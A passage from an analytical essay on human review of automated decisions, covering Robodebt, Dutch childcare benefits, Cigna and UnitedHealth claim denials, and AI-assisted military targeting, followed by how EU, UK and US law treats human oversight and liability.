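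On this evidence, most of the blame moves along the chain, and a smaller part may vanish when the next link is a machine. The director's actual responsibility doesn't change, because it depends on what the director knew and controlled, whoever the public blames. Whether the public blames the wrong person depends on how much power that person had. It was reasonable to punish a Zurich delegate who could have been fair, though not to let A off so lightly. It was plainly wrong to punish Oexl and Grossman's intermediaries more for a choice they had no power to make fair.

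Misplaced blame also harms claimants, because the errors continue. If the benefits agency dismisses the caseworker who signed the hospital patient's letter, the next caseworker will have the same screen, the same 7.2 minutes for each file and another 100 wrong recommendations a month. Only the director can change the threshold or the target, and a director who has escaped blame has less reason to change either.

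## Four chains that did harm

Four kinds of real chain resemble the hypothetical benefits agency: Australian welfare debt recovery, Dutch childcare benefits, American health insurance and military targeting. The two benefits cases are the best documented, and official inquiries have examined both. The evidence on health insurance concerns Cigna and UnitedHealth, and comes mostly from internal company records and pending lawsuits. The evidence on military targeting concerns an Israeli system and an American strike on an Iranian school. It is weaker because much of it rests on anonymous sources.

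### Robodebt: debts without a caseworker

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, which Australians came to call Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. It used a simple rule, not machine learning. According to ACS, the professional body for Australia's technology workers, the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt.

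Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims A$500 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so the rule assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If A$1,000 is enough to disqualify her, the department will demand all 13 payments back, a total of A$6,500 that she doesn't owe. The rule works for people with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

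Before the scheme, officers usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for pay records. Those records would have shown the woman's 13 fortnights without pay. Robodebt removed most of this work. People received a letter asking them to explain the difference online, and the system used the average if they didn't reply or couldn't find payslips that might be five years old. The department went from about 20,000 of these cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In most of them, only the person who supposedly owed the money was left to check the figure.

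The government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023), or about A$2,000 each. Mothers told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in Prime Minister Albanese's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

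The scheme removed people from individual cases, but many people still worked on the scheme itself, and several of them warned of problems. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal still went to Cabinet in 2015 with an assurance that it needed no new legislation. In early 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned the head of Human Services that the scheme was raising debts people didn't owe, and likened it to stealing from them. In 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

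The welfare appeals tribunal had more power than any of these people, but only over one debt at a time. Terry Carney, one of its members, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The department didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the department kept averaging other people's incomes. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions struck down the practice while the scheme continued. The scheme ended only after the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that the debt was unlawful.

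The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed section of its report. They were five officials and Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who had been social services minister when the scheme began, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In 2026 the NACC found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The NACC didn't refer either of them for prosecution, because their key admissions to its investigation aren't admissible in criminal proceedings.

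It cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the investigators attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask an obvious question about why the legal advice had changed, a finding Morrison rejected. The two conclusions are compatible, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, but together they show how bad advice from subordinates can protect the person in charge.

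Others faced milder consequences. A public service inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 and offered another A$475 million in 2025. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the sealed section is now public and all the investigations it recommended are complete.

Robodebt is therefore evidence that removing human checks can do great harm, but it is weaker evidence that restoring them would have been enough. Officers with time to ask for payslips would have caught many of the errors, but hardly any if they had been ordered to accept the averaged income unless the claimant disproved it.

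### The Dutch reviewers who didn't know why

In the Netherlands, officials did review the cases. The tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and later checked whether parents were entitled to them. From 2013 it used a "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as a system that scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Unlike Robodebt's rule, this model learned from data. An official manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores but, Amnesty reported, received no information about why the model had scored them so high.

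DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An official who had known that citizenship had raised a score could have discounted the score or complained. Without knowing this, the official had a file and a warning that something was probably wrong with it, which may encourage a reviewer to keep looking until they find something.

Under the tax authority's strict reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. If a mother received €10,000 and was €100 short on her own contribution, a careful official would find the shortfall and she would then owe the full €10,000. More careful review could therefore increase the harm, because officials were checking whether the paperwork was complete and had little power to adjust the penalty to the size of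 the mistake.

The model's share of the blame is uncertain. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents and caregivers to the system. Its FAQ, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), more cautiously calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. The FAQ's account fits the record better, because a fraud team also pursued whole groups of parents for using the same childcare agency, and the repayment rule would have ruined many families however their files had been selected.

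Someone inside objected in this case too. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority's benefits office, wrote in a memo that the office had acted wrongly towards one such group of parents and should compensate them. Managers didn't act on the memo, and the public learned of it only in 2020. The country's highest administrative court could have stopped the practice but upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

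A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the government that followed. Prosecutors declined to bring a criminal case against the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, but these fines mostly moved money within the state.

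Later findings suggest that the scandal led to less change than the resignation implied. The Parliament's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that the regulator found public authorities, including municipalities and the police, kept using discriminatory algorithms throughout 2023. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

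### Cigna's batches of denials

The doctors who signed denials for the American insurer Cigna had far more formal authority than the Dutch officials. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna did this very quickly using a system called PXDX. The system flags claims that don't match a list of tests and procedures the company accepts for particular diagnoses, and Cigna's doctors then sign off on the denials in batches.

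Company records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the benefits caseworker's 7.2 minutes a file, the same claims would have taken 36,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, and a former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took about ten seconds. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.

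Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their positions, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records, and Cigna doesn't list them among the information reviewed, so the two accounts may differ less about what the doctors reviewed than about how long they took.

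Cigna also argues that PXDX speeds up payment for correctly coded claims and only identifies claims that Cigna has a right to refuse. If the list were always right, having a doctor spend longer on each claim would add nothing. Nick van Terheyden's case shows how the list could be wrong. Van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. The second doctor evidently had some information from the records but still applied much the same logic as the list, so more time with the file might not have helped.

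Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and calculated that this would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. At the estimated rate, patients would appeal about 890 of them. Cigna acknowledged in a presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test. Cigna points out that these reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care, but they can still leave a patient with the bill.

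Some executives wondered whether such fast denials were legal. A former official who had helped to conceive the programme said they sent the idea to the legal department, which approved it. The executives had asked a proper question and received an answer, and nobody overrode them. But this approval can't show that each claim later received a medical review.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let other claims proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the decision relied on Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate medical need. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the patients ask the court by 29 October to let them sue on behalf of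 a larger class, and that written arguments continue until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and the date of the next review

UnitedHealth's process is harder to judge, because the company says its algorithm has no part in denials. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care for older patients who leave hospital for a nursing facility, and uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each will stay. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors. These doctors make every denial individually and,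 the company says, without relying on nH Predict.

In principle, this design protects patients, since a coordinator acting alone can only help them. But the same filing says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay. Two patients with identical injuries might have predicted stays of 14 and 20 days. If the coordinator follows the predictions, the first patient could face a denial almost a week earlier, even if the doctor who signs it has never seen the prediction. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators use their clinical judgement to set the schedule and that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, requires regular assessments anyway. The tool's influence therefore depends on how free coordinators are to ignore it.

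A STAT News investigation, summarised by Healthcare Dive, found that UnitedHealth pressed employees to follow the algorithm and stop payment when patients stayed beyond the predicted date. STAT reported that managers wanted stays to be within 1% of the prediction. For a 14-day stay, that is a little over three hours, which would leave almost no room for judgement. UnitedHealth denies using the algorithm to decide coverage.

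According to *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, the patients who are suing say denials typically came after about 14 days of care, although their plans covered up to 100. Their complaint also says more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. These figures suggest that very few of the tool's possible errors reached anyone who could correct them. They can't establish that the tool is wrong nine times in ten, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

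One of the plaintiffs is the estate of Gene Lokken, who entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies any liability but admits that Lokken received physical therapy that July, that he or someone acting for him appealed, and that it didn't cover the services he received after the denial.

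For the remaining claims, the court must decide whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required the company to hand over documents about the tool's design, the coordinators' incentives and its internal AI Review Board. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But because UnitedHealth began using both together, it is unclear from the increase alone which of them caused it.

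The current schedule, set by Elkins (2026) in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. So neither insurer has yet had to defend its human reviews at trial.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender rated residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. An officer then approved a name, other software helped track when the person was at home, and the air force bombed the house, often with the family inside.

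The officers said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90% accurate and then approved its wide use. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them were not militants. One officer said they spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours.

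What the officers checked matters even more than how long they took. They said they mainly confirmed that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. This would reveal an error if the system had marked a militant's wife, but not if it had marked a male civil defence worker whose phone use resembled a militant's, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone, however long the check lasted.

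The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Officers could still have made 20-second checks if they ignored that rule or commanders tolerated the speed, so the denial and the officers' account conflict more over what the system was than over how it was used. Outsiders can't settle either point without the army's records. One officer said the army treated errors "statistically", which suggests that it judged the overall error rate acceptable and didn't ask who had approved each wrong name.

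### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives a toll of at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents. Klare (2026) puts it above 170 in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

American officials told Klare's sources that the military had relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. The campaign covered more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Many teams worked at once, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Maven can also help a chain of command approve strikes,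 but that it was unclear exactly how the military was using it in Iran.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that the military had provisionally found the United States responsible for the strike and traced it to outdated targeting data. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had its own website. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame human analysts. It adds that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite photographs with earlier ones.

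The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two main failures: colleagues had missed an intelligence analyst's note about the site, and the military's systems didn't share information with one another. If so, someone in the organisation already had the relevant fact. Each later reviewer could have worked carefully and still approved the strike, just as the benefits agency's three checkers all miss a hospital stay that isn't on their screen.

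This reporting doesn't establish whether Maven or any other AI system nominated the school, who verified it or how long they took. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target. Lawmakers were still demanding the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold its report until after the November elections. It is therefore too early to say whether Minab was a failure of AI. Human error wouldn't rule out a role for fast software, because a planning system that saves days of work may also remove the days in which someone would have found the note. At a September hearing in Washington, critics similarly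 warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to verify targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The evidence from earlier strikes is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined the first American uses of AI targeting in Somalia and found more civilian harm after the technology was introduced and no evidence that it had reduced harm. This counts against claims that AI had made strikes safer, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, since the pace and type of strikes can change for other reasons. The United States has acknowledged one civilian casualty in strikes for which it used AI to find threats, which may be the first such admission by any military. Airwars, which records civilian deaths in war, identified the casualty as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

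### Where the links failed

| Kind of chain and example | What the reviewer had to go on | Reported time per case | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare debts (Robodebt) | Usually no official reviewed the debt | None | The claimant could dispute it |
| Childcare benefits (Netherlands) | The file, but no reason for the score | Not reported | Ask for proof, but not soften the repayment rule |
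| Health insurance (Cigna) | Codes and coverage policy | 1.2 seconds (Cigna disputes this) | Refuse to sign the denial |
| Health insurance (UnitedHealth) | Clinical information | Not reported | Coordinators could approve; doctors could approve or deny |
| Military targeting (Lavender) | A name and little else | About 20 seconds (the army disputes the account) | Reject the target |
| Military targeting (Minab) | Outdated data | Not established | Not established |

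Distance did the most damage when it left people without information they needed. The Cigna doctors, the Lavender officers and the people who planned the Minab strike all reportedly lacked facts that would have exposed a mistake. The reporting gives less reason to think that merely being closer to the people they harmed would have changed what they did.

Division mattered most in Robodebt and, if the reports are right, at Minab. One Australian department ran the scheme while another had the legal advice against it, so an official could keep the proposal going by misleading colleagues in the other department. At Minab, the analyst's note and the target list were apparently in different systems.

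Short review times alone don't prove that people defer to the machine. A person who signs every 1.2 seconds may trust it, but may also have no time to check its decisions. One former Cigna doctor called the process "very frustrating", which doesn't suggest trust. Training people to be more sceptical wouldn't help much in such jobs unless the employer also gave them more time and better information.

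Lack of power explains the Dutch case better than deference does, because even reviewers who read a file closely could not prevent an absurd penalty. Cigna's doctors and the Lavender officers had the formal power to refuse, but it is unknown whether they could have used it often without trouble from their superiors.

People objected in most of these cases, usually through the proper channels. The Australian lawyers wrote advice, Taylor wrote to the head of her department, Palmen wrote a memo, the Cigna executives consulted their lawyers, and the analyst in the Minab case left a note. None of them could stop the programme, and most of their objections went to people already committed to it or never reached anyone who could act. Appeals worked better for the few who made them, but each appeal settled a single case. The outside reviewer who ruled for van Terheyden got the $350 bill paid but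 had no power to reopen the roughly 60,000 other claims the same Cigna doctor had denied that month.

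## What the law requires of the person in the chain

The state laws that put Cigna's doctors in the chain protect patients only if they require more than a signature. European, British and American rules differ on this point, and some might accept someone who signs the machine's output without reading it.

### When a signature doesn't make a decision human

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the European Union since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person must then at least be able to give their side, contest the result and have a human step in.

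Under guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without influencing the result. A caseworker's signature on each decision is therefore not enough to show that the benefits agency's decisions aren't solely automated. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they consider all the relevant data. The analyst and the clerk clearly fail this test. The caseworker who sees only "95, non-compliant" probably fails it too, however conscientious, because the screen doesn't show the hospital stay, which is relevant.

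The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) considered a company earlier in the chain, the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase anything that was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

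The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

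The court also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it lacked the information. The woman would have been sent from one to the other, much like Arendt's citizen looking for someone to hold responsible in a bureaucracy.

The CJEU didn't ask how carefully anyone at the bank had read the application, which matters for a chain of relays. Suppose an outside vendor scores the agency's claimants, and caseworkers stop payments to nearly everyone who scores above 80. On the court's reasoning, the vendor's score is already a decision, even if a caseworker and a team leader sign off on it. The judgment applies less clearly if the agency runs the model itself, because the court was worried about a gap between two organisations. The 2018 guidelines would then be the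 more direct way to challenge the signatures.

The court did not quantify "strongly". Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. This is a problem for a scoring company, which must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score. One solution would be to treat every credit score as a decision.

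A score that counts as a decision can still be legal if one of Article 22's exceptions applies, and the CJEU left it to the German court to determine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. If no exception applies, Article 22 prohibits the practice even if nobody complains, which matters in systems where few people appeal. In a 2025 case about another credit company, the CJEU added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated result.

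Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a looser version, under which a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. On 21 October, member states agreed their position on the wider package of data-protection changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the other EU institutions were to follow, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing text applies until those negotiations produce a law.

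### The AI Act's capable overseer

While the GDPR restricts decisions, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the organisations that build and use them. Its oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the main duty, which falls on the provider, the firm that supplies the system. The provider must make it possible for overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

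- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

All five items concern what overseers are able to do. A caseworker who can veto recommendations but approves all 1,000 could have all five abilities and not use them. The item on automation bias is especially weak, because a provider could try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning, and people tend to stay biased despite such warnings. The provider couldn't give the caseworker more than 7.2 minutes per file, because the agency sets that limit.

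The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The clerk couldn't fill this role, having no authority over the decision. The caseworker could, and a claimant's lawyer might argue that "support" includes enough time and access to hospital records, although the article mentions neither.

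That duty does not require anyone to review every output. The agency could assign oversight to what Gaube and colleagues call the compliance layer. Their example is a hospital compliance officer who orders a model retrained on the basis of patients' reports. An officer with that power might protect more claimants than another signature on each file would.

The Act comes closest to requiring an actual check in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A team leader who countersigns because the caseworker has already looked wouldn't satisfy this rule. But two people who compare the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

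These duties are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites delays in technical standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities as the reason. It does not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

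A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so an agency that installs one now could have more than three years before it must meet Article 14. The exemption for a private bank's system has no end date.

The Omnibus also softened a separate duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Employers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26, which is stricter, still requires trained overseers. The Commission must also now publish guidelines on that article, which could settle what "support" includes.

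### Britain, Washington and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been free to automate significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

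Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. At the benefits agency, a risk score selects the claimant and supplies nearly everything on the caseworker's screen, so profiling accounts for most of the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, wrote in guidance under the earlier law that reviewers must do more than make a "token gesture". They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available data, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

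A relay who only passes outputs on would fail that test. But the Act lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. A minister under pressure to cut costs could in principle declare that approving a list is enough, though Parliament would have to agree. British courts also don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, so a scoring company in Britain can argue more easily than one in the EU that somebody else made the decision.

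In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies. The memorandum calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and it presumes that many decisions about federal benefits qualify. Agencies had a year to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing, an impact assessment, trained operators, suitable human oversight and a route of appeal.

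A system can be high-impact under the memorandum whether or not a human oversees it, so an agency can't avoid that classification by adding a signature. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a decision falls outside Article 22 if the human review counts as meaningful. The memorandum is vaguer about what the overseer must do. It requires oversight "suitable" for the use, and an agency could probably persuade itself that a quick approval was suitable. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the safeguards in some cases, and a claimant generally can't sue to enforce an internal government memorandum.

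California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is much more specific. It bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision, and they must consider the recommendation of the patient's own provider, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. If a doctor signs denials without seeing patient records, as former Cigna employees described, the insurer would struggle to show that it had complied.

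The law sets no minimum time, but a record showing 1.2 seconds for a file would be strong evidence that nobody considered a medical history. A larger weakness is that the law covers only medical necessity, so an insurer could argue that it denied a claim on coverage grounds because the codes didn't match the policy. State insurance law also doesn't reach most employers who pay their staff's medical bills themselves, or the private Medicare plans at issue in the UnitedHealth case.

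| Rule | Would a relay who only passes on or signs satisfy it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, the decision stays solely automated | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Possibly, if the system lets them understand and override it | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Only if they have competence, training, authority and support | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
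| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No, unless ministers define involvement more loosely | In force since February 2026 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Unclear, but adding one doesn't exempt the system | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
| California SB 1120 | No, a clinician must consider the patient's case | In force since January 2025 |

### Who pays when the signature was wrong

An agency usually remains liable for compensation even when a caseworker signed the decision. In most legal systems, employers are liable for their employees' carelessness in the course of their work. Under the GDPR, people can likewise claim compensation from the organisation that controls the data. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the CJEU held that such an organisation can't escape liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake.

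The signature can still expose the employee to other penalties. Htin cites a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but they charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received probation.

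Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge", an idea close to Elish's moral crumple zone, and attributes the driver's distraction to attention fading during passive monitoring. That only partly excuses the driver, who could have followed a rule against watching television. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to stay alert while monitoring a system that seldom needed help, and the criminal case didn't punish that choice.

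Social workers who use risk scores face a similar problem without having broken any rule. Htin notes that people blame them for ignoring the data if they override the score and a child dies, and for enforcing the bias if they follow it and it proves discriminatory. Htin also argues that regulators who require a task people can't reliably perform are in effect requiring a breach of duty. The AI Act may add to this risk. If a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions, according to *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. An agency could then cite a manual that tells caseworkers to examine every file carefully, without mentioning that it gave them 7.2 minutes to do so.

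Htin's preferred remedy starts with a formula that American courts often use to decide whether someone was negligent. The judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose a call to check why a claimant missed an interview takes 20 minutes and costs the benefits agency $10 in wages. One recommendation in ten is wrong, and a wrongful stop costs the claimant at least $600, so the expected loss is $60 a case. Even if calls revealed only half of the errors, each would prevent an average loss of $30 for $10.

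By this measure the agency is negligent if it doesn't arrange the calls, because it can afford the $10,000 and could hire more staff. The caseworker probably isn't negligent, because 1,000 calls would take 333 hours and the caseworker has 120. A court could easily miss this difference if it asked only what a reasonable caseworker would have done about one file.

The formula is harder to apply when a human can't check the machine at all. Htin's example is a tool that detects tumours from patterns the human eye can't see, so the burden of verifying its output is practically infinite. Htin fears courts will then judge in hindsight and treat the accident itself as proof that somebody was careless.

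Htin would keep that blame off the reviewer by holding the deployer negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job around human abilities. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised safety standard. Developers and deployers would both have to monitor systems in use and report failures.

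These duties would put more of the burden on those who can change the system. But a developer could defend itself largely with documents showing that it had followed each step of a standard, and this paperwork might be as much a formality as the signature it replaced. Under strict liability, the deployer pays for wrongful harm whether or not anyone was careless, so the deployer would have less reason to prove that the caseworker was at fault. Htin rejects strict liability for developers, partly because it would make them pay for misuse they couldn't foresee. That objection hardly applies to a benefits agency that knows one recommendation in ten is wrong.

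The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will extend strict liability for defective products to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a victim would struggle to prove how a complex AI system caused their injury, a court may presume the link, which could help a patient injured by a diagnostic system. But the directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property and excludes purely financial loss, so it would not help a claimant who only loses income.

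### Whether the duty creates the ritual

Green's objection that oversight rules lend respectability to flawed systems applies to several of these laws. An employer who must have an overseer will appoint one, and it is easier to document the appointment than the oversight itself. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies already doing this with Article 26, which does not yet apply. When asked how they assign human oversight, teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough.

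The GDPR and the British Act also give organisations a reason to pass off empty human review as meaningful. If the benefits agency openly automates its decisions, claimants can demand human intervention and an explanation of the logic. The special rules on automated decisions no longer apply if the agency persuades everyone that its caseworkers' review is meaningful. An agency can therefore owe its claimants less with an empty review that nobody has exposed than with no review.

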